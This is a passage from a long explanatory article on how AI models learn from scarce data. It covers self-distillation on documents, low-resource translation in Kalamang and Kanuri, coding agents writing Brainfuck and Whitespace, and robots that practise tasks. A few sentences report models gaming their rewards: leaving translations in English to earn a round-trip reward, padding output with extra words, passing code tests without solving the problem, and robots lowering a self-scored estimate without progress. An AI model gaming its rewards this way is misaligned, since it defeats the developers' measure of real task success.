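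Tang and colleagues also found that generators trained by reinforcement learning produce texts that are good individually but become alike, as R-Zero's questions did, so each additional text teaches less. Reinforcement learning may therefore suit cases where a developer can generate only a few texts per document, and varied prompts may suit larger runs. Tang and colleagues were testing their own method, but they describe it as a baseline for others to beat, and prompts are easy to try.

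### Matching a copy that can see the documents

On-policy self-distillation doesn't require generating a large synthetic collection. One model serves as both student and teacher, as in the method of Sick and colleagues, but the teacher's prompt contains the documents instead of an answer the model proposed.

Suppose the document is the knitting machine's service manual. The student receives a question about the machine and writes an answer from memory. The teacher receives the same question, the manual and the student's answer. For each position in that answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next word. The training loss is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities:

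loss = (1/*N*) Σ D( *p*(next word | question, manual, answer so far) ‖ *p*(next word | question, answer so far) )

where *N* is the number of words in the answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this formula for a teacher that sees a worked solution instead of a manual. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text it trains on, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

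Suppose the answer so far is "Oil the carriage after every", and the manual specifies 40 hours. The teacher gives "40" a probability of 90%, and the student gives it 20%. If we lump all other words together, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. At the word "the" earlier in the sentence, both give nearly the same probabilities, so the divergence is close to zero. Most of the correction therefore falls on the words whose probabilities the manual changes.

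This method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't need a verifier to mark answers right or wrong. The teacher's probabilities reflect more information than the student's because the manual is in the teacher's prompt, so the outside signal comes from the documents.

The student can only learn what the teacher can do with the documents in view. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay that recommends the method for learning from deployment, also assumes that the model can already learn the right things within its prompt. If the teacher misreads a wiring diagram, the student learns the misreading, and it won't learn to diagnose a fault from a teacher that can only quote the manual. The feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes a serious error, because the teacher has to continue an answer it would never have written.

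A teacher model that sees only documents may not be good enough to train a student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compared teachers with different material in their prompts. When the teacher saw both an article and a worked answer to the question, the student reached 89% accuracy under strict marking. The student did substantially worse when the teacher saw only the article, and worse still when the teacher saw only the answer. A firm that has only a manual would have to write worked answers or have a model write them, which brings back the risk of training on mistakes.

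More feedback isn't always better. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that training the student to match the teacher's intermediate reasoning as well as its answers made it better at using software tools but worse at maths and science. The proposed explanation is that the student also copies the habits, redundant checks and wrong turns in a long chain of reasoning.

### Forgetting earlier material

Learning one manual can overwrite part of what a model learned from another. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by having SEAL learn passages one after another. After each update they retested it on the earlier passages, and its accuracy on them gradually fell. The model did not collapse, but a firm that added a document every day would soon notice the losses.

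One remedy is replay, or mixing older material into each new round of training. Yang and colleagues did this with general web text. A firm can also keep all its documents and train on them together. That avoids the problem of training on documents in sequence, but the firm must retrain on the whole archive each time it adds a document.

The choice of training method may also affect forgetting. According to the essay on learning on the job, self-distillation changes the model only as much as the task requires, whereas training it to predict every word of a transcript teaches it a lot of irrelevant detail. However, *iSDFT* (2026) argues that standard self-distillation favours learning new material over keeping the old, because it treats the teacher's prediction as the complete solution and moves the student all the way towards it.

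The teacher also has to change over time. According to *Denser ≠ Better*, a teacher with frozen weights is stable but eventually goes out of date, while one that quickly follows the student copies the student's mistakes and teaches them back to it. The most reliable option in those experiments was to update the teacher at intervals and freeze it in between.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add capacity instead. Their system periodically activates unused parameters and distils recent knowledge into them, leaving the older ones stable. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model generates practice material about what it has just learned. They report that both phases help a model learn new facts, but a model that needs new parameters for each batch of knowledge will eventually have to grow.

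### In the prompt or in the weights

Someone with a small archive can use retrieval instead. In the 2024 experiment, retrieval was about four percentage points more accurate than EntiGraph. The search placed the right article among the top eight results for 99.6% of questions, so the gap might have been smaller with a messier archive.

Newer training methods have outperformed retrieval in some tests. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 8B model that beat retrieval by a relative 4.4% on the questions Yang and colleagues had used. Training beat retrieval in five of six settings across three sets of questions and several models. Combining training with retrieval gave a gain of 9.1%. Since the combination also did best in the 2024 experiment, the two approaches seem to complement each other. Training on an archive probably helps a model interpret the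 pages it retrieves.

These results come mostly from small models, which don't make full use of the text in their prompts. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 86.1% when the right article was in its prompt, and no 8-billion-parameter model in Yang and colleagues' experiment came close to 86.1%. If a document fits in a strong model's prompt, putting it there is therefore hard to beat on accuracy.

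Whether training takes less computation than putting documents in the prompt depends on how many questions people ask. In the EntiGraph experiment, the model trained on about 910 million tokens, counting both passes. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, so this is equivalent to reading about 2.7 billion tokens. If the model would otherwise read one 5,000-token article per question, training takes less computation overall after about 550,000 questions. If it would otherwise read the whole archive each time, the threshold is only about 2,100 questions. Both figures leave out the computation needed to write the synthetic text, which would raise them considerably.

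A developer can store the model's processed version of a prompt to avoid processing it again, but this takes a lot of memory. According to the essay on learning on the job, Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt. A 5,000-token article therefore needs 1.6 gigabytes, and the archive of 1.3 million tokens needs about 416 gigabytes, three times as much as the model's weights. Knowledge in the weights takes up no additional memory. But by the essay's calculation, pretraining leaves only 0.075 bits of storage for each training token, which is one reason so much detail is lost. Compressing the stored prompt can reduce this difference in storage per token.

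Retrieval has practical advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. If the manufacturer corrects the manual, the firm can replace one file, whereas a model trained on the old version needs more training and may still repeat the outdated instruction. Retrieval can also show the user the page an answer came from. Training makes more sense for stable material that many people ask about, or when answers depend on connections across an archive that a search for a few pages would miss.

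### What the documents leave out

Yang and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how rewriting can help without adding facts. They treat the source as a network in which some entities are directly linked to others. A language model trained on the source learns only those direct links. EntiGraph picks two entities at random, and if a chain of links connects them, it writes out the connection, which the language model then learns. For example, if one page of the manual says that thick yarn needs a loose tension and another says that a loose tension needs heavier weights on the fabric, a synthetic text can state that thick yarn needs heavier weights.

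Learning is fast at first, then slows, and stops when the model knows every connection that some chain supports. In a large random network where each entity has λ outgoing links on average, with λ above 1, the share of pairs that end up connected is

*C* = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

*C* is about 88% with three links per entity, 63% with two, and 34% with 1.5. The ceiling falls quickly as the documents become sparser, and more synthetic text doesn't raise it. This calculation ignores real models' ability to generalise from what they learned elsewhere, but general knowledge won't include a setting that applies only to one discontinued machine.

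EntiGraph also prompts the generator to write about entities that may be unrelated, which could lead it to invent a link. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of the synthetic texts for a few books by hand and found no factual errors, though they warn that texts generated from a complex research paper might contain more. Tang and colleagues instruct the generator to keep strictly to the source. Neither precaution is a verifier, and a small model writing its own material will probably make more mistakes than GPT-4 did.

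An isolated error in the generated texts may do little harm, since hundreds of other texts contradict it. A generator that consistently misreads a table is a worse problem, because the error can appear in most of the texts about that table, and the model then learns it as thoroughly as it learns the facts. Generating more text from the same page doesn't correct the error, but checking a sample of the texts against the source might. If the manual doesn't cover something, the firm has to ask a repairer or record some repairs, then add the results to the documents.

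## Languages with little written material

More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar book and a dictionary, though most have far too little text to train a translation system (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*). Rare programming languages are also short of text, but anyone can test a program by running it, while only a speaker can tell whether a sentence in a rare human language is right.

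### Translating Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark for it called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences with English translations. It then translates 50 short sentences in each direction.

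The benchmark uses chrF, which scores a translation by counting the short runs of letters it shares with a human translation. A score of 100 means a perfect match. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results for translation into Kalamang. The best model in the original tests scored 45.8, though its prompt could hold only parts of the book. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 with the whole book in its prompt.

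This doesn't show that Gemini was better than the linguist, because with so few test sentences a score can easily be off by a few points. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the standard deviation was about 3. Aycock and colleagues add that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences during the test, and that chrF ignores word order. Still, the model learned a lot from a single prompt, scoring 17.4 without any materials and 58.2 with them.

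### Example sentences and grammatical explanations

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book the models were learning from. They split it into its translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and its grammar explanations. They then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and scored its translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that takes word order into account.

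| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The book's example sentences alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, they scored 3.6 points lower, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid them out neatly with a word-by-word gloss. The remaining gap had little to do with grammar. Across all the prompts, the score depended closely on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt, and the book's explanations did no better than the words they contained would predict.

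GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in tests by Shaw and colleagues, scoring 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the example sentences alone and 58.2 with both.

The problem may be the form of the explanations rather than grammar itself. The Kalamang book describes the language for other linguists and doesn't try to teach it. Aycock and colleagues also tested whether models could tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from one with its words out of order. The book's explanations again didn't improve on its examples alone, but a structured list of the language's features, such as its usual word order, improved accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. For translation, though, Aycock and colleagues recommend that people collecting data for a rare language focus on translated sentences.

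### What Kanuri speakers thought

Kalamang's test sentences are short and easy, so Shaw and colleagues built a more realistic test in Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around northeast Nigeria but very little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitised, extracted 2,001 translated sentences from it, and had native speakers translate new test sentences about everyday life and humanitarian aid.

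GPT-4.1 scored between 18 and 24 on chrF, compared with 58 for Kalamang. A linguist who knew little or no Kanuri worked from the grammar and a dictionary and scored 19 on the everyday sentences, about the same as the model.

Native speakers then compared the model's sentences with those of other native speakers, without knowing which were which. On a scale where 100 means they couldn't tell the two apart, the model's best score for natural phrasing was 15. To test meaning, speakers translated the sentences back into English, and an English speaker picked the version closer to the original. The model's best score on this test was 35. In one case, advice to keep away from a person shouting in public came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

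Even native speakers don't verify translations perfectly. The Kanuri translators disagreed about which wording was most natural, and a native speaker's translation turned a toad in one English sentence into a salamander. Native speakers are also far too slow to score a training run. If a model made eight attempts at each of 20,000 sentences and a speaker needed a minute to judge each attempt, judging one pass through the data would take about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

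### Back-translation

Back-translation, which Rico Sennrich and colleagues described in 2016, is the standard way to bootstrap a translation system. Suppose a developer wants to translate English into Kalamang and has a thousand translated sentences and many untranslated Kalamang stories. The developer first trains a model to translate Kalamang into English and uses it to translate the stories. Each machine-translated English sentence, paired with the Kalamang original, becomes a training example for the English-to-Kalamang model.

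The direction of translation matters because the new model is trained to produce sentences that real speakers wrote. The machine's mistakes are all in the English, which the model uses only as input. The stories therefore provide an outside signal about how people write Kalamang, but much less information about what the words mean.

A weak first model causes trouble here. The Kalamang word for "dog" is *bal*. If the first model translates it correctly, every story about a dog becomes a useful example. If the model has never seen the word and keeps translating it as "fish", the new pairs train the next model to write *bal* whenever someone mentions a fish, and adding more stories reinforces the error.

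Aycock and colleagues tested one round of back-translation with NLLB, a small translation model from Meta. They first trained it on the examples from the Kalamang book, then added about 400 more sentences, either with machine translations or with the human ones.

| Training data | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from the book | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| Book examples and back-translated sentences | 32.0 | 31.6 |
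| Book examples and human-translated sentences | 38.7 | 36.9 |

Back-translation made the system worse at writing Kalamang, probably because the first model's translations had too many errors. It helped with translation into English, because the system could already write good English and needed only the rough meaning of the Kalamang. The human translations helped much more in both directions. This was a single round with very few sentences, so it doesn't rule out better results with more text.

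### Systems for 1,600 languages

Meta has applied back-translation on a much larger scale. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system meant to cover 1,600 languages. Many of them have no translated text apart from the Bible, and some don't have even that. Where untranslated text exists, the system translates it automatically, then filters the results. One filter uses a model trained on many languages to check whether the original and the translation have similar meanings. Others check for repeated text and "translations" that just copy the original.

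However, a meaning filter depends on knowledge of the language, so the rarest languages are again the hardest. *Translate-R1* (2026) reports that measures like chrF miss corrupted meaning, and that language models asked to judge directly aren't good enough at rare languages. It instead translates each text back into English and has a model compare the two English versions. The model needs only English to do this, but a good match doesn't prove that the rare-language sentence reads naturally, or even that a speaker would understand it.

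Speech recognition has similar coverage. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), also from Meta, handles more than 1,600 languages and can attempt one it wasn't trained on if the user supplies a few recordings with transcripts. Speakers need to provide far less data than for a conventional training set, but someone still has to record and transcribe the speech.

### Learning to use a dictionary

Another approach is to train a model to make better use of whatever materials a language has. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models on eleven rare languages and varieties, including four kinds of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, relevant dictionary entries, a few translated examples and, where available, passages from a grammar. The reward was the chrF score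 of the model's translation against a human one.

They then tested the models on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang, with the same kinds of material in the prompt. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 18 to 27. Training the same model to imitate the human translations instead lowered its score to 9, although this method did better on Romansh. Imitation had apparently led the model to memorise its training languages and made it worse at using a dictionary for a new one.

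The dictionary and the examples again mattered most. When the researchers removed one type of material from both training and testing, the score for translation into Kalamang fell from 34.6 to 26.3 without the dictionary and to 27.3 without the examples, but only to 33.2 without the grammar. These scores come from an automatic measure, without confirmation from speakers, and are well below those of the large models on the same benchmark.

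This training still depends on people, because a human translation determines every reward. Šnajdr and colleagues mention a method by Attia and Aji (2026) that doesn't need human translations. Models translated a sentence from English into Aymara, Friulian or Wolof and back, and were rewarded when the result closely matched the original. But a model could get the full reward by leaving the sentence in English. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) found that models can also exploit rewards based on meaning by being wordy, and adds a separate step to restore the proper form of the language.

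### The same problems in Python and in Brainfuck

Programming languages allow a cleaner test of how much rarity hurts performance, because researchers can pose the same problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. It used five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has just eight commands, each a single symbol. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

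In Python or JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, with full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% on the first attempt, and every solved problem was from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Letting the model run its program and correct it up to five times raised the best result to 11.2%.

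Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. Coding agents are models that can create files and run programs as they work. The agents could test programs any number of times and had three official submissions per problem. They worked through all 80 problems in one session, so they could reuse code from earlier problems. This table shows the share of problems solved in the four languages that both studies used.

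| Language | Public projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, up to five corrections | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

Python, by comparison, has 684,596 projects by the same count. GPT-5.4 went from almost complete failure to almost complete success without new training, using only better tools and more chances to test its work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% when run as an agent. But weaker models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, gained little from the same tools.

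The original gap overstates the effect of rarity, because these languages are difficult by design. A person would also find Brainfuck much harder than Python, however much Brainfuck they had read. Most little-used languages are closer to a common one, and examples in the prompt help more with those. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

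### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 directly wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck that failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes that passed.

This works because a Brainfuck program stores its data in a row of numbered cells, and the programmer has to remember what is in each one. In Python, the programmer can name the cells and reuse tested code for tasks such as printing a number. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. GPT-5.4 had solved only two with a single attempt at each problem, so being able to run and correct programs probably helped as well.

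Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the method on to weaker models. Written advice based on Opus's work helped little, but a small library of helper code, with no solutions to the problems, helped much more. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, up from 5. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved only from 4 to 7. One model's practice can therefore help another without changing the second model's weights, as long as the second model can use what the first one built.

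An agent can run a Brainfuck command to see what it does, but it needs a speaker to test a Kalamang sentence.

### Rewards from running the code

The same check can supply a reward for training. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a system that does this in any programming language. The model reads a problem and writes a program, and the system compiles it if necessary and runs it on test inputs. If the program gives the wrong output or takes too long, the reward is zero. The tests check only the program's output, so the same problems and tests work for every language. To add a language, such as the statistics language R, the developer writes a short configuration file that specifies how to install it and run a program.

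Checking answers by running programs removes much of the need for human-written examples in a rare language. Absolute Zero also used this method, but all its problems were in Python, which its models already knew well. In the closest case so far, Strozzi's small text-editing language, practice helped but the gains soon shrank.

Running a program on tests is also a less exact check than Lean, because the tests cover only a handful of inputs. A sorting program might pass even though it fails on lists with repeated numbers. *TritonRL* (2025), which trains models to write code in Triton, a language for programming graphics chips, warns that a model can learn to exploit such gaps and pass the tests without solving the problem.

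### The cold-start condition

A model can learn from a verifier that rewards correct attempts only if it already succeeds occasionally. This requirement is the cold-start condition. Suppose a model writes a correct program in a rare language once in 10,000 attempts. The probability that 100 attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing.

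| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With 1,000 problems and 100 attempts at each, the model in the last row would succeed about ten times in 100,000 runs. That might be enough for it to start learning, very slowly, if what it learned from those ten successes carried over to other problems. Once the success rate reaches 1 in 100, the same number of runs produces a thousand successes, so the first few successes take by far the most runs.

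Sharma and Chopra had five models attempt each of the 80 problems eight times in Whitespace, and all 3,200 attempts failed. If the average success rate had been even 1 in 1,000, this would have happened only about 4% of the time. A developer who began reinforcement learning from single attempts like these would get a reward of zero for almost all of them.

Yet GPT-5.4, one of those five models, solved all 80 Whitespace problems when it worked as an agent with an interpreter, so tools could also be a way past the cold start. A developer could collect the programs that agents write this way, then train the model to write them without the tools. Sharma and colleagues tested agents but didn't train them, so whether this works for Whitespace is an open question. It also wouldn't help a model like Kimi K2.5 much in Shakespeare, where it solved only two of 80 problems even with the tools.

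Another option is partial credit, which translation has by default. Even a poor translation shares some letters with the right one, so chrF nearly always gives a slightly better attempt a higher score. But partial credit can't replace missing information. When Šnajdr and colleagues trained a model without the dictionary, examples or grammar, its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps, at 0.29 out of 1. With all three, the reward reached 0.68.

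The most direct solution is to start with human examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) first trained a model on 5,000 human-translated Tibetan-Chinese sentence pairs. Reinforcement learning on about 90,000 further samples then rewarded translations for being close in meaning to a reference. Similarity of meaning rose from 0.56 to 0.72, as expected, since the training rewarded it. BLEU, an independent measure based on matching words, rose less, from 0.40 to 0.45.

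## Robots that practise on their own

A robot also needs human examples before it can learn from practice, and these are harder to collect than translated sentences. People put text on the web for their own reasons, but folding a shirt leaves no record of the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. Someone has to create that record by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely while it stores its camera images and joint movements.

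Once a robot succeeds at a task some of the time, it can practise. When it practises folding a shirt, for example, the outside signal is whether the shirt ends up folded, regardless of what the model predicted. But each attempt takes time, a person or a system has to check whether it worked, and someone usually has to unfold the shirt before the next attempt.

### What an hour of teleoperation yields

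*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training on up to 96 two-armed robots at once. In one task, the robot packs a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box, which takes two to three minutes. At that pace, a teleoperator working without a break could make 20 to 30 attempts an hour. Six teleoperators succeeded in 75% of their attempts, so one teleoperator would produce roughly 15 to 22 good demonstrations an hour, and fewer after allowing time to empty the box.

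At 30 recordings a second, that hour also contains 108,000 moments, but most of them show the same phone on the same table and look alike. A skilled operator rarely gets the charger stuck, so the recordings seldom show how to free it. A robot trained only to imitate them can make a small mistake that puts it in a position no demonstration covers, and then make a bigger mistake.

Developers have collected demonstrations on a large scale anyway. The model in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, across many tasks and types of robot, before it began to practise. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to produce 20,000 hours of demonstrations.

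### Estimating the steps left

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues had robots score their own practice. They began with PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter Google model trained on images and text. In the imitation stage, the model learned to predict the demonstrator's next movement and the number of time steps left before reaching the goal. The second prediction needs no extra labels because the number of steps left can be counted from the recording. At step 30 of a 100-step recording, for example, 70 steps are left.

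The robot then practises while a frozen copy of the model looks at the camera images and estimates the steps left. If *d* is that estimate, each action earns

reward = *d*(before the action) − *d*(after the action)

Suppose the robot has to push a blue block to a red one. If a push lowers the estimate from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the block slips sideways and the estimate rises from 40 to 45, the reward is −5. Training makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards from that point on, with each later reward counting 10% less than the one before. When the estimate falls almost to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

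The estimate can reflect fairly subtle problems. In a task where one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg, it rose when the robot dropped the peg and stayed high after the robot picked the peg up at an angle that wouldn't fit.

Practice can also make a robot faster than its demonstrators, since a shorter route earns the reward sooner. In a toy navigation test, the demonstrations passed through five unnecessary points on the way to each target. Imitation reproduced these detours, but the routes soon became nearly direct with practice.

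This loop resembles R-Zero's majority vote because the model supplies its own score. But the score depends on images of what happened to the block, so the loop includes information from the world, even if the model sometimes misreads it.

### Ten per cent of the demonstrations

Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, a set-up in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a board. People had recorded 181,020 demonstrations for the simulated version. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained the robot on some of these, then had it practise following instructions to move one block to another.

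| Test | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks, 10% of the demonstrations | 45% | 75% |
| Real blocks, 20% or 80% of the demonstrations | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Simulated blocks, demonstrations on real blocks only | 22% | 59% |
| A real board with a banana, after earlier practice on real blocks | 63% | 85% |

In the first test, imitation on 80% of the demonstrations reached a 60% success rate. Practice reached 75% with only 10% of the demonstrations, plus practice attempts equal to about 1% of the full collection. Roughly 47% of the instructions in the collection are block-to-block. If the recordings have the same mix, about 850 practice attempts improved the robot more than 59,500 extra demonstrations did, so each attempt helped, on average, at least as much as 70 demonstrations.

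The exchange rate was much lower for inserting the peg, which the researchers also simulated. There, 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts beat 10,000 demonstrations and came close to 15,000, so an attempt was worth somewhere between two and four demonstrations. (A small model generated all of these demonstrations, after the researchers had trained it on 800 that people recorded.)

The block test also favours practice somewhat, because the robot practised exactly the kind of instruction the researchers tested, while the demonstrations covered many kinds. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that practice also improved the robot's performance on other instructions, but they give no figures.

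The real robots practised for about 20 hours per experiment, with one person watching three or four of them. In these experiments, imitation worked no better with 80% of the demonstrations than with 20%. Adding similar demonstrations had apparently stopped helping, whereas practice exposed the robots to their own mistakes.

### Tasks missing from the demonstrations

The last two rows of the table test skills that the demonstrations didn't cover. Moving from real blocks to simulated ones mostly changes how the scene looks. The banana requires different movements, because it spins if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. The model used for the banana had already practised with real blocks, in addition to imitating demonstrations. After about eight hours of further practice on two robots, it had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

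Ghasemipour and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they describe it as acquiring new skills far beyond the demonstrations. The robot could already move the banana correctly in 63% of attempts before it practised, and the task was still to push something across a board. They also did not run the robot equivalent of a pass@k test, so the practice may only have amplified an existing skill. The result does show that a model can score practice on an object that appears in none of its robot data.

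It could do so largely because of pretraining. The researchers repeated the simulated experiment with a scorer whose image and language parts had been pretrained separately rather than on images and text together. Robots using this scorer did worse after training on 80% of the demonstrations than robots using the ordinary scorer did with 20%. Pretraining on human-made pictures and captions had therefore replaced a lot of robot data.

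### Practice with human corrections

Recap, a method from Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, keeps people more involved. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake. A second model learns from these attempts to predict how long the robot will take to succeed, if it does. The system uses this prediction to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the robot trains on all the labelled actions. In use, it is prompted only for the better kind. This way the robot can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

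Recap more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on two hard tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on most tasks. The amount of practice and correction varied:

- For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over both.
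- For assembling boxes, each of two rounds had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.
- For folding one T-shirt with its collar facing up, two rounds of 600 unaided attempts brought success to 97%. The robot had often failed from the same starting position before.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots to train one model on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. After imitation learning, the model's average score was 0.76. (On the longer tasks, the score gives partial credit for completed steps.) Reinforcement learning on stored data, which included demonstrations, earlier successes and failures, and human-guided exploration of mistakes, raised the score to 0.88 before the new practice began. Four hours of practice, or about 60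 hours of robot time in all, then raised it to 0.95, with people still stepping in when the robots needed correction.

The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* separates these human contributions more clearly. Across five tasks, average success was 36.3% after demonstrations and 81.0% after people had corrected the robots' attempts. The robots then practised without any new human movements to copy and reached 97.3%. These are the results by task, each from 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed training data:

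| Task | After corrections | After practice | Robots practising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 |

In the practice stage, the robots trained only on their own successful attempts, but their failures determined which parts of those attempts they trained on most. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of images from just before it, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more often on what the robots did next. With 16 robots packing phones, success reached 86.7% with this search but only 64.2% when the system sampled successful attempts evenly, which was worse than before practice. A successful attempt consists mostly of moments the robot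 already handles well, so sampling evenly gives the difficult moments little weight, much as pretraining gives little weight to rare facts.

Both 2026 papers report better results than Recap, but each compares against its own version of Recap. The version in the fleet experiment had one round of improvement, whereas Recap needed two on the boxes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is best.

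### Replacing demonstrations or refining them

Practice was much better at replacing later demonstrations than the first ones. In the LanguageTable simulation, it made tens of thousands of extra demonstrations unnecessary, but the robot had already learned from thousands. Among the experiments with a reported starting success rate, the lowest was 22%, so none of those had the cold start that stopped the models writing Whitespace.

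In the fleet experiment, human corrections supplied 45 of the 61 percentage points gained after the demonstrations, and practice supplied 16. By that measure, practice mostly refined what the robots could already do. But it also removed 86% of the remaining failures, cutting them from about one attempt in five to one in 37, which could decide whether a packing line can use the robot at all. The trained robots also outperformed the teleoperators, who averaged about 81% on the same tasks, so the human movements didn't limit how reliable the robots could become.

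More corrections might not have achieved the same result. When the researchers collected corrections from larger fleets, success levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third. They suggest that people may have been unable to watch so many robots closely enough.

### Judging attempts and resetting the scene

A robot that scores itself can learn from attempts that only look successful. In the peg task, the cameras couldn't see whether the peg was fully inserted, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a bonus when the simulator registered a true success. A real robot would need another sensor or a person to check. The estimates are also unreliable for kinds of failure that weren't in the demonstrations. When practice continued too long, the success rate could fall again, possibly because the robot was learning to lower the estimate in ways that no longer helped with the task.

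These errors do the most harm to skills the robot rarely gets right. Suppose a detector recognises every success but also accepts one failure in ten. If the robot succeeds in 80% of attempts, about 2% of the accepted attempts are failures, but if it succeeds in only 5%, about two thirds of them are.

Recap and the fleet system avoid much of this by having people judge the outcomes, but that takes labour. In the 96-robot run, operators had to label 9,834 attempts in one day, at about 24 a minute, and reset the scenes as well. Typically, an attempt lasted 3.2 minutes and a robot started a new one every 4.1 minutes. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were working at any moment, although faults accounted for 1.3% of robot time.

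LanguageTable needed far less help because the blocks usually stay on the board, so the end of one attempt can be the start of the next. The person on duty only had to retrieve fallen blocks and shuffle the board every few minutes. Repairing an old knitting machine is at the other extreme, because the robot may break an irreplaceable spring on its first attempt.

Some human help continues after training. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's models for its customers evidently still needs a remote intervention team. It says in a statement on Physical Intelligence's website that newer versions of the models have reduced the team's fatigue.

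### Practice in real time

A faster computer doesn't speed up physical practice, because a shirt still takes just as long to fall. The 96-robot run used 660 hours of robot time, which would take one robot almost four weeks of continuous work. Using more robots shortens this time, but someone has to buy, maintain and reset them.

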